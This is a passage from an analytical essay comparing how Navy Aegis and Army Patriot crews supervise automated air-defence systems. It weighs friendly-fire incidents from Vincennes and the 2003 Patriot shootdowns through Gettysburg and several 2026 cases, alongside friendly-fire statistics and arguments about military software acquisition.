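Scharre makes a stronger case for the Navy. He compares Aegis crews to "high-reliability organizations," such as air traffic control, which keep accidents rare through constant practice and attention to near misses. Hawley told him that Aegis crews learn from using their system at sea every day, while Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment." The Army judged Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, which discouraged them from making training harder. These differences could plausibly produce a real difference in skill, but Hawley had long experience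 with Patriot and had not studied Aegis crews in the same depth.

### Whether the Navy's approach is safer

Scharre wrote that there had been no accident like *Vincennes* in nearly thirty years. That record ended with the *Gettysburg* shooting in December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison. Military Times reported that investigators found rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the shooting, so the cruiser's crew lacked some of the advantages that Scharre and Hawley had credited to the Navy. Scharre had partly allowed for this by describing Aegis crews as safe "at least during peacetime."

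The four accidents do not clearly rank one system above the other. Aegis crews shot down two aircraft, in 1988 and 2024, and killed 290 people. Patriot crews shot down two in 2003 and killed three. Aegis is far worse by deaths, but Patriot looks worse by frequency because both of its accidents happened within two weeks.

The Army's friendly-fire rate of 18 percent is also a poor measure of how safe the crews were. It comes from

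F / (F + E) = 2 / (2 + 9)

where F is the number of friendly aircraft engaged and E is the number of enemy missiles engaged. If the same crews had made the same two mistakes while engaging 400 enemy missiles, the rate would have been 0.5 percent. That is about the same as *Gettysburg*'s two targets as a share of the Navy's Red Sea engagements. Measured against coalition flights, the Patriot crews shot down one aircraft in every 20,500. There is no comparable public figure for Aegis.

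The crews also did different work. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles can leave too little time for people to control each step, so some of Patriot's reliance on automation was unavoidable. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at following aircraft. Aegis crews follow aircraft every day, so their advantage at recognizing them may come as much from their mission as from the Navy's attitude to automation.

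A larger watch could have helped the lieutenant in the Tornado case, who had no one nearby with another source of evidence. But the much larger teams on *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* still made fatal or nearly fatal mistakes. Scharre thinks more automation might have prevented the *Vincennes* shootdown, because a system following a well-written rule should not have fired on an aircraft sending a civilian code. The outcome would have depended on how the rule treated Flight 655's code, which military aircraft can also use.

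The comparison suggests that a service's habits may affect the kind of errors its crews make more than the number. The Army encouraged trust in Patriot, and its crews accepted false tracks and labels. The *Vincennes* crew relied on people and overlooked correct data. However, *Gettysburg*'s crew, in the supposedly skeptical Navy, also trusted faulty equipment.

### Software as another explanation

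*Machine Failing* (2024) traces *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns and the *McCain* collision to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. On this view, differences between crews matter less than these flaws, which the services share. Patriot's misclassification of aircraft supports this view, since testers had found the problem before the war. Hawley also complains that the Pentagon usually tests how people work with a system when it is too late to change the design.

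ARI goes further and argues that the conditions for good oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. Aegis is a partial counterexample, because each crew can rewrite and test the system's automatic rules. But no rule can make up for an IFF reply that never reaches the display, so better software and better crews are both necessary.

### Patriot and friendly fire in 2026

The war with Iran has produced new incidents, but little evidence about how crews supervised their systems. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six aircrew ejected safely, according to DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets*. Many commentators blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot. But New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cited a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti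 F/A-18, so it would be premature to count the case against Patriot.

On March 9 an explosion damaged homes in Bahrain. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) compared video of a launch with images of the damage. They concluded, with moderate to high confidence, that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighborhood and caused most of the damage when it exploded at low altitude. The images cannot show whether the battery was in automatic mode or what its crew knew.

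On December 4, an American aircraft shot down a U.S. F-16 during Iranian drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the investigation is still under way.
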